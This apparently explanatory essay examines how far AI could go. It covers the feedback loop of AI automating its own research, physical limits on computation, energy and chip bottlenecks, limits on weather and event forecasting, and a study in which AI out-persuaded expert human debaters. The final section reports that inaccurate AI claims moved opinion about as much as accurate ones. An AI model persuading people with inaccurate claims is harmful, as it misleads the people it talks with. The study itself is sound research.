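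Even if the barrier exists, Genewein and colleagues think large groups of human-level systems might still reach superintelligence. But if new concepts require physical experiments, AI might improve only as fast as those experiments allow.

### How fast could the feedback loop run?

In the 1960s I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, predicted that after the first machine more intelligent than people there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", as quoted in *When AI Builds AI* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Good's argument leaves out an important possibility: if each improvement is harder to find than the last, better and better researchers might only just keep up with the growing difficulty.

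Economists measure this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency means how much ability developers get from a given amount of computing power. If r is 0.5, researchers have to double their cumulative effort twice to double efficiency once.

Suppose AI does all the research, and twice as efficient software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But the workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the time required changes by a factor of

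2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 100 days.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 1,449 days | 14.6 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 35 days | 1.7 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 5 days | 11 months |

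An r of 1.2 would imply infinitely many doublings in about two and a half years, which is absurd. At some point r would have to fall below 1, if only because hardware has physical limits. The model can describe an acceleration for a while, but not where it ends.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, they calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. In an earlier analysis, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated a roughly 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into one.

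These results are sensitive to r. In the simple model, the pace increases tenfold after about 7 doublings of software efficiency (a 128-fold gain) if r is 1.9, but after about 20 doublings (a millionfold gain) if r is 1.2. For comparison, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The estimates of r come from a period when researchers, chips and data all increased together, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from extra research effort.

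### What could slow the loop down

Computing power may be the most important uncertainty. AI systems doing research need chips to run experiments, and a million of them sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, computing power is a much weaker constraint. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle how large the experiments must be.

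Some improvements may also help only with more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, progress would stop once further software improvements required more chips than were available.

Tasks that AI can't do well could be another constraint. Suppose two stages of training each use half the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that stage no longer needed any computing power, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It could continue only if AI also learned to improve the other stage.

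Training also takes time, and a large run can last three months or more. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if each generation takes a fixed time, growth can be extremely fast but cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. But in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the same research institute argues that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so both might get faster too. Developers can also improve an existing model with further training instead of starting again.

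### Thorstad's and Chollet's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that predicting sustained, accelerating growth in AI capabilities is an extraordinary claim, and that its supporters haven't provided enough evidence for it. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the same rate takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Thorstad also observes that exponential increases in computing power have tended to bring only linear gains in abilities such as playing chess.

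The value of r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so that difficulty counts against an explosion only if r is below 1. The comparison with chips also changes if AI does the research, because a company could run 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking chips from other work. Each equal step in chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so a linear rise in rating is not necessarily a small gain in usefulness. The loop depends on how much each gain speeds up research.

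Thorstad is more convincing when he doubts that growth could accelerate for long. But Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of progress into months or less, which might happen even if r fell below 1 soon afterwards.

In his 2017 essay, which also used the no-free-lunch theorem, Chollet objected that a brain is only a small part of what makes people capable, because most of our ability comes from language, tools and the work of earlier generations. In his view, no individual has designed something more intelligent than themselves, but civilisation as a whole might. He added that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet it progresses at a roughly steady rate while using exponentially more people and money.

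Hall thinks a machine with human-level intelligence would be enough to build an artificial scientific community, and he sees no upper bound on what such a community could learn. The community's AI researchers would also start with the library human civilisation has built up, so they wouldn't need to recreate it.

The comparison with science also leaves out that, if AI did the research, each discovery could make the researchers more intelligent and quickly add many more of them. Better microscopes help biologists but do neither. Chollet's point about resources is still serious, because an r well below 1 would produce steady progress from exponentially growing effort. Cunningham and colleagues also report that in industries from farming to semiconductors, past discoveries haven't sped up new ones enough to keep growth steady without more and more researchers. So the objection depends on whether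 AI research has unusually high returns, which has to be measured.

### What has happened so far

AI companies report that AI does a rapidly growing share of their research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to rate the work. GovAI's official summary of Chan and colleagues' paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, adds that by September OpenAI's systems routinely completed research tasks that would take the company's staff days.

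Even so, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Arithmetic helps explain why. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed, AI would have to do half the work instantly. Writing code is also only one part of research, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

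Workers' reports of how much AI raises their productivity vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic survey in which the figure was about 4. The code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code doesn't always mean more progress.

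Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to estimate whether the loop can already sustain itself without more people or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. They assume a return to research of about 1, meaning that a tenfold gain in software efficiency takes about ten times the research effort. The loop would therefore sustain itself if 15 more points made research about ten times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive with each point.

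The evidence suggests that the actual gain is smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, each point has added about 9% to their productivity (4^(1/16) − 1). Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the gain were twofold, each point would have added only about 4%. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger.

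This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' estimates of r, which describe what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop while people still do much of the work, and an average over the past year and a half may understate the effect of the next point. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Models are also getting better at research judgement. In an Anthropic comparison of decisions about what to do next, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

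Researchers disagree about what to expect. Field (2026) interviewed 25 of them for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Researchers at those companies see more of the evidence, but they also have more reason to believe in what they are building.

A self-sustaining loop might also improve some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to make algorithms more efficient from the broad abilities that the rest of the economy needs. Computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster, so AI could become far better than people at making algorithms efficient while improving slowly at running a hospital or choosing which scientific question to study. An AI system would then have built a successor that was more capable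 in one field, and extending the gains to other fields would require other kinds of data and feedback.

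## How far away are the physical limits of computation?

AI systems run on physical machines, and the laws of physics limit how much computation any machine, whatever its design, can do with a given amount of energy, matter and space. The important question is how high these limits are.

### Heat from erasing information

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer has to release heat whenever it erases information. For each bit, the heat is at least

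E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

The reason is that two different states of an isolated physical system never turn into the same state. So if a computer sets a memory cell to 0 regardless of what it held before, some trace of the old value must survive elsewhere. If the trace isn't in another part of the memory, it is in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

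Ordinary logic constantly erases information. An AND gate takes two bits and returns one, and if it returns 0, the input could have been any of three pairs. A NOT gate erases nothing, so there is no minimum energy it must dissipate. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd explains that von Neumann was wrong to think every logical operation had to dissipate kT ln 2 of energy. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any computation with reversible steps, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs.

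Landauer's limit therefore applies to erasing information and not to computing as such. But a reversible computer has to keep its intermediate results until it can undo them, which takes extra memory and time, and it still has to erase its errors. Running a computer colder doesn't get around the limit either, because on Earth the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the computer saved.

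### Limits on speed, memory and distance

To compute anything, a machine has to move from one state to a clearly different one, and quantum mechanics limits how fast it can do so. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, prove that the change takes at least

t = h/4E

where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. An earlier bound used the spread of the energy instead of the average. The spread can be as large as we like for a given average, so that bound put no ceiling on the speed of a machine with a fixed energy budget.

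To prove this, Margolus and Levitin write a quantum state as a combination of parts with different energies, each of which oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. Two states are fully distinguishable when a quantity called their overlap is zero. The real part of the overlap between the starting state and the state after time t is a weighted average of cosines, one for each energy. When x is positive, cos x is never below 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). If we apply this to each cosine and take the weighted average, the sine terms cancel when the overlap is zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h. So the overlap cannot reach zero before t = h/4E.

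One joule therefore lets a system switch between two states at most 6 × 10³³ times a second, or half as often if it has to pass through a long series of different states. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that only a very restricted set of states can reach the limit, and that a state with random noise mixed into every part of it never can. The theorem may also not limit computing speed by itself. In 2017 the physicist Stephen Jordan described quantum systems that compute arbitrarily fast for their energy, and argued that a true speed limit also needs assumptions about how densely a machine can store information and how fast it can send it.

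Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in 1962: c²/h, where c is the speed of light, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of computer. Lloyd notes that critics thought Bremermann had misread the uncertainty principle, but his figure is only a factor of four below the one Lloyd gets from the newer theorem.

Memory has a limit as well. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein argued that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

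I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole actually reaches the bound.

Finally, a signal needs at least t = d/c to cross a distance d, where c is the speed of light. Light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). A very large computer can do many things at once, but its distant parts can't exchange signals very often. The delay is worse in the brain, where nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second at best. A signal takes at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide, enough time for light to travel 450 kilometres.

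### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

In 2000 Lloyd used these limits to calculate the maximum performance of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If all its mass became usable energy, it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. It could store about 10³¹ bits, far below Bekenstein's bound, because Lloyd counted the states hot radiation could actually have in that space. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, although each consists of many simpler ones.

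No usable machine will come near Lloyd's figure. The computer's memory would be a plasma at over half a billion degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion, and nobody knows how to contain or program one. Errors are just as serious a problem. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would mean passing 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power of the Sun, through the surface of a one-litre box.

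A kilogram of solid matter contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit, and the bits changed as fast as the forces between nuclei and electrons allow, Lloyd estimates that the computer could do 10⁴⁰ operations a second. But if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the computer would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, over a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. To avoid this, it would have to be almost perfectly reversible. A room-temperature machine that could get rid of a kilowatt of heat could erase at most 3.5 × 10²³ bits a second, so heat is likely to limit computers long before quantum mechanics does.

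### The brain on the same scale

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, Landauer's limit would allow it to erase up to 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, but nobody knows how much computation it actually does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate how much would be enough to do the brain's tasks:

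- Work out what it would take to model the brain's cells and connections in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does.
- Find a part of the brain whose job an artificial system can roughly do, such as the retina, and scale up from there.
- Use the brain's energy supply and Landauer's limit to calculate a maximum.
- Use the amount of communication within the brain as evidence of how much it computes.

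Carlsmith measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. He gives the most weight to the first method, which suggests that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is enough. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He stresses that he is not a neuroscientist, that the field has no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

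By comparison, a chip operating at Landauer's limit could do 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule if a low-precision operation erases about ten bits, as Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes.

| Computation needed to match the brain | Carlsmith's view | FLOP per joule at 20 watts | Advantage of a chip at Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | Low end of the plausible range | 5 × 10¹¹ | 60 million times |
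| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | More likely than not enough | 5 × 10¹³ | 600,000 times |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | High end of the plausible range | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 6,000 times |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | Under 10% chance of needing more | 5 × 10¹⁹ | None |

Estimates of how much more computation a machine could do than a brain on the same 20 watts range from an enormous amount to none. But a machine can use more power. A gigawatt data centre uses as much as 50 million brains. If all of that power went to H100s, they could do about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. This would match 1.4 million brains if a brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and about one brain if it needs 10²¹. So even on a very pessimistic estimate, physics allows a machine to have as much raw computation as a person, and it would be a strange coincidence if the limit were just above that point.

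A machine needs more than raw computation to be capable, however. Carlsmith points out that it would also need enough memory, fast enough access to it and the right software, which may be very hard to create. The scaling laws also imply diminishing returns, so a machine with a thousand times the computation of a brain would not be a thousand times as intelligent.

### How much further could the technology go?

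The limits engineers could actually approach are much lower than Lloyd's. In the Forethought note, Tom Davidson estimates how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) effective compute could grow before reaching them.

Davidson estimates that software could become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient at learning. A person's learning up to adulthood takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is what a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs in 30 years. Davidson assumed that GPT-6, which didn't exist yet, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train and would use each operation about as well as a person does. Software would then need to improve by five orders of magnitude to learn as efficiently as people. He adds four to ten more because people spend little of their time on focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible way to learn. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a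 midpoint of 12.

This is his shakiest estimate. It depends on Carlsmith's very uncertain range and on a guess about a future model. It also compares a model that starts from random parameters with a child whose brain was already shaped by evolution, so some of the model's apparent inefficiency may come from having to learn what the child is born with.

Davidson calculates that chips could become about six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient before reaching Landauer's limit, from 10¹³ FLOP per joule in 2025 to 3 × 10¹⁹. Reversible computing could go further. However, Ho and colleagues think a transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to hold a bit reliably, which would leave only four or five orders of magnitude for ordinary irreversible chips.

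Chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude on Earth. Davidson estimates that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share might rise a hundredfold. Davidson also estimates that solar power could increase the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these two increases give a factor of 300,000. Capturing all the Sun's light in space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

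Davidson's total is therefore about 23 orders of magnitude with energy from the Earth, or 32 with all the Sun's energy. Forethought calls the work a "rough research note" and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. Davidson also left out regulation and diminishing returns, either of which could slow progress much earlier.

The estimate for present chip technology is more careful. Ho and colleagues considered three ways in which a chip loses energy: switching transistors, charging the wires between them, and leakage. Leakage turned out to be minor. For the transistors, they multiplied the energy of each switch by the number of switches in a 4-bit operation, which could be anywhere from 30 to 3,000. For the wires, the energy of an operation is

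E = C × L × N × V²

where C is the capacitance per metre of wire (how much charge it takes up per volt), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires the operation charges and V is the voltage. They drew random values from a plausible range for each quantity and repeated the calculation many times.

Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of an H100 after adjusting for precision. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the remaining gain might well be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The estimate excludes reversible, analogue, optical and in-memory computing. Forethought still used the estimate in 2025.

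The table shows how long it would take to cover these distances at recent rates of growth. It uses the annual growth that Genewein and colleagues report for algorithms and investment, and the doubling time of 2.7 years that Ho and colleagues give for the energy efficiency of AI chips.

| Source of growth | Room left (orders of magnitude) | Recent growth | Years to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 3-fold a year | 25 |
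| Efficiency of present chip technology | 2 | Doubling every 2.7 years | 18 |
| Efficiency of chips near Landauer's limit | 6 | Doubling every 2.7 years | 54 |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 2.5-fold a year | 13 |
| Chip production with all the Sun's energy | 14 | 2.5-fold a year | 35 |

The last column is arithmetic rather than a forecast, since growth could speed up if AI takes over the research or slow down if money runs out. But it shows that exponential growth could close even an enormous gap to the physical limits within a few decades.

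### Shortages that come first

Developers need electricity, memory chips and money, and whichever is scarcest determines how fast they can build. A shortage of any of the three could stop the growth of computing power many orders of magnitude below its physical limit.

Electricity could become scarce within a few years. If better hardware and rising investment together increase computing power 3.75-fold a year, while the energy needed for each operation halves every 2.7 years, AI's electricity use nearly triples every year. At that rate, it would grow a hundredfold in a little over four years, reaching the 10% to 30% of the world's electricity that Davidson treats as a maximum share. Power stations and grid connections often take longer than that to build. Chips have saved additional energy by using less precise numbers, but developers already use 4 bits for some work, so they have little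 precision left to give up.

Investment that grows 2.5-fold a year rises almost a hundredfold in five years. At that rate, if AI hardware took half a percent of the world's economic output today, it would take about half of all output five years from now. Investors would stop well before that unless AI made the economy grow extraordinarily fast.

Electricity may also become a larger share of the cost of computation. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 worth of electricity over five years. If chips become much cheaper, the price of electricity will limit how far the cost of computation can fall.

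Memory is a problem because three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need, and a new factory takes years to build. Even when there is enough memory, moving data in and out of it takes a lot of energy. According to Ho and colleagues, the arithmetic in a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses more than 500 times as much energy as the operation, so chips have to reuse each number many times after fetching it. Sending a bit to another chip takes 1 to 10 picojoules, and a signal takes at least 600 clock cycles to cross a 100-metre hall.

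These shortages wouldn't necessarily stop AI from becoming cheaper to use. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms reduce the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They add that more advanced systems might need much more computation, which would use up some of the savings. They also expect growth in any finite system to slow long before it reaches a theoretical maximum.

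### Dettmers's case that the limits are close

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that make models run on less hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that people who expect AI to keep improving forget that computation is physical. A computer has to bring distant information together before processing it, and shrinking transistors improves the efficiency of arithmetic much faster than that of moving data. He gives the example of the memories built into a chip, where the larger ones use the same technology as the smallest but are slower because they are further from the circuits that do the calculating.

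Dettmers thinks that GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as faster memory and 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. He expected better ways of connecting chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. Until recently, better chips supplied much of the exponential growth in resources that AI progress needs, at little extra cost. Without better chips, developers have to pay for all of that growth, so he expected only one or two more years of scaling.

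A week later, Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarised a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level software for AI chips. Fu argues that developers waste most of the hardware they already have. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' capacity, and running the finished models often uses less than 10%. He adds that the models of 2025 were trained on old hardware, so they did not yet show the effect of the newest and largest clusters.

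Fu's first point is right, but better use of the chips wouldn't gain developers much time. Even perfect use would make training only five times as efficient. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of growth. Chips are also often idle while waiting for data, the problem Dettmers describes.

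The 207-fold gain that Ho and colleagues expect is harder to reconcile with Dettmers's claim that GPUs have nearly stopped improving. But Dettmers is mainly concerned with cost and the movement of data, while Ho and colleagues estimate energy use and count mainly the short wires inside arithmetic units. Their ceiling leaves out much of the energy needed to fetch data from memory, so a complete system will probably gain less.

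The Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising at its recent pace in September 2026, but that doesn't refute a forecast that allowed for progress until the end of 2027. Dettmers could be right that scaling is about to become too expensive. His evidence concerns GPU prices and the way engineers currently arrange processors and memory, so the bottleneck he describes is a practical one.

Dettmers also argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support two larger brains. If he is right, that is a reason to expect machines to go further, since human digestion doesn't limit a data centre's energy supply. The brain also shows how much a better design might achieve. If it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts, it is about 35 times as energy-efficient as an H100. It also keeps its memory and processing in the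 same place.

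## What can greater intelligence not achieve?

Even a machine with all the computation that physics allows might not be able to achieve much. In noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence couldn't beat a careful ten-year-old, because either player can always force a draw. The game limits what players can achieve, however intelligent they become. AI might likewise keep improving yet gain little power if the world is too hard to predict or control. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

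### Why forecasts run out

If a forecaster's measurements of a chaotic system are off by δ at the start, the error after a time t is roughly δe^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast is useless once the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Ganguly uses essentially this formula for the prediction horizon. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, so that λ is about 0.46 per day. Measurements ten times more accurate then extend the horizon by only ln 10/0.46, or about five days, and measurements a hundred times more accurate extend it by about ten. To see an extra year ahead, we would need measurements about 10⁷³ times more accurate. The result depends a lot on the doubling time. Lorenz (1975) put it at two to four days in the global models of the time, in which case a tenfold improvement adds between 7 and 13 days.

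A more intelligent forecaster could reduce δ by combining measurements more cleverly, and could build a better model of the atmosphere. But better reasoning would not change λ, which is a property of the atmosphere.

On this formula, better measurements always buy some extra time. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the weather is worse than that, and Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains why. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models, and ignore any variation inside a box. Suppose such a model gives good forecasts for seven days. If we halve the width of the boxes, the model can represent smaller swirls of air, but errors in smaller swirls grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

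7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

So even with infinitely small boxes, the forecast would fail after two weeks. Lorenz wrote that this interval "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

This is a physical argument, not a theorem. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid flow behave this way. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that the main objection is to Lorenz's own model, which was two-dimensional and emphasised a distribution of energy that doesn't fit large weather systems well. Simulations with better physics still show a limit of around 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

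### A month of weather, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained on decades of weather records. They used it to run a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere and compared the result with the weather that followed. They then calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes, and ran the forecast again. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020.

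Adjusting the starting states reduced the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of longer runs, the adjusted forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days. The adjustments were about as small as the usual errors in weather records. Vonich and Hakim conclude that large-scale weather may be predictable for much longer than two weeks.

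But finding the right starting state requires knowing the future weather, so nobody can use the method to make a real forecast. The adjustments to that state may also partly compensate for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to a different neural network, Pangu-Weather, that network's error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), supports this worry. They left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, and the forecasts improved by about as much. They then adjusted both, but kept a change to the starting state only if it helped Pangu-Weather too. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%. Changes that help both models are more likely to be real corrections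 to the weather records, although some of the agreement is inevitable because they kept only changes that helped Pangu-Weather.

These networks may not be able to test Lorenz's argument at all. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors on which the argument depends. They attribute this to the training data, which leave out small, fast movements of air. The version of Pangu-Weather with one-day steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps shows error growth much more like Lorenz's, and its forecasts last only 2 days, though it also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add an error. Vonich and Hakim can reply that they compared their forecasts with the real atmosphere, which does contain the small movements. That is a good reply, but it leaves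 open how much of the match came from fitting the forecasts to weather that had already happened.

So the two-week limit on weather prediction is less certain than it was, but nobody has beaten it with a forecast made in advance. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine leading AI models for a simulated year and found that many became unstable, drifted or lost track of the seasons.

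A supposed limit on prediction may apply only to one method of predicting. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an older estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. Today's neural networks do it with about 40 years of data, and by common measures they beat the best physics-based models. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today, whereas a neural network learns patterns that apply to many different days.

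### Are people already near the limit?

Nobody can calculate a prediction horizon for elections or wars, because no agreed equations describe them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chance limits these forecasts too, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also think AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them.

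This could be true because even a perfect forecaster can score only slightly better than a good one when the outcome is uncertain. A common measure of forecasts is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not), so lower is better. If an event really has a 70% chance of happening, someone who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and someone who says 60% has 0.22. Knowing the exact probability therefore lowers the expected score by only 0.01.

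It also takes many questions to tell the two forecasters apart. If they answered 50 such questions, the worse one would still come out ahead more than a fifth of the time. A Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, has about that many questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a statistical dead heat between the people and AI systems that compete in it. People took the top two places in the spring 2026 contest, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer contest, two of the spring's top ten people and two of its top AI systems were in the top ten again.

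AI has quickly caught up with people at forecasting. *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* cites work by the Forecasting Research Institute showing that in 2023 AI was slightly worse than ordinary people and far worse than superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. The post adds that the gap "hasn't lasted". Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* describes superforecasters as, in effect, the standard for human performance on ForecastBench, which continually compares AI and human forecasts.

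These results refute the view that forecasting needs a kind of judgement machines lack, but they are consistent with the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who would expect AI to match the best human forecasters and then stop there. The next few years will be a much better test, since AI that keeps improving should forecast clearly better than people unless chance really is what limits accuracy.

The limit on forecasting accuracy also depends on what the forecaster knows. An event may have a 70% chance given what is in the newspapers and a 95% chance given the private views of ten legislators. An AI that read every local paper and speech might find evidence that no human team has time to look for. So we can't infer from the errors of today's best forecasters how much of the future is due to chance.

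### The evidence on persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's view looks much weaker on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

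In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI or a person then tried to persuade them in a text conversation, and they rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

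| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect was about one point larger after the coaching, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

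The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it match the length and speed of their replies. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

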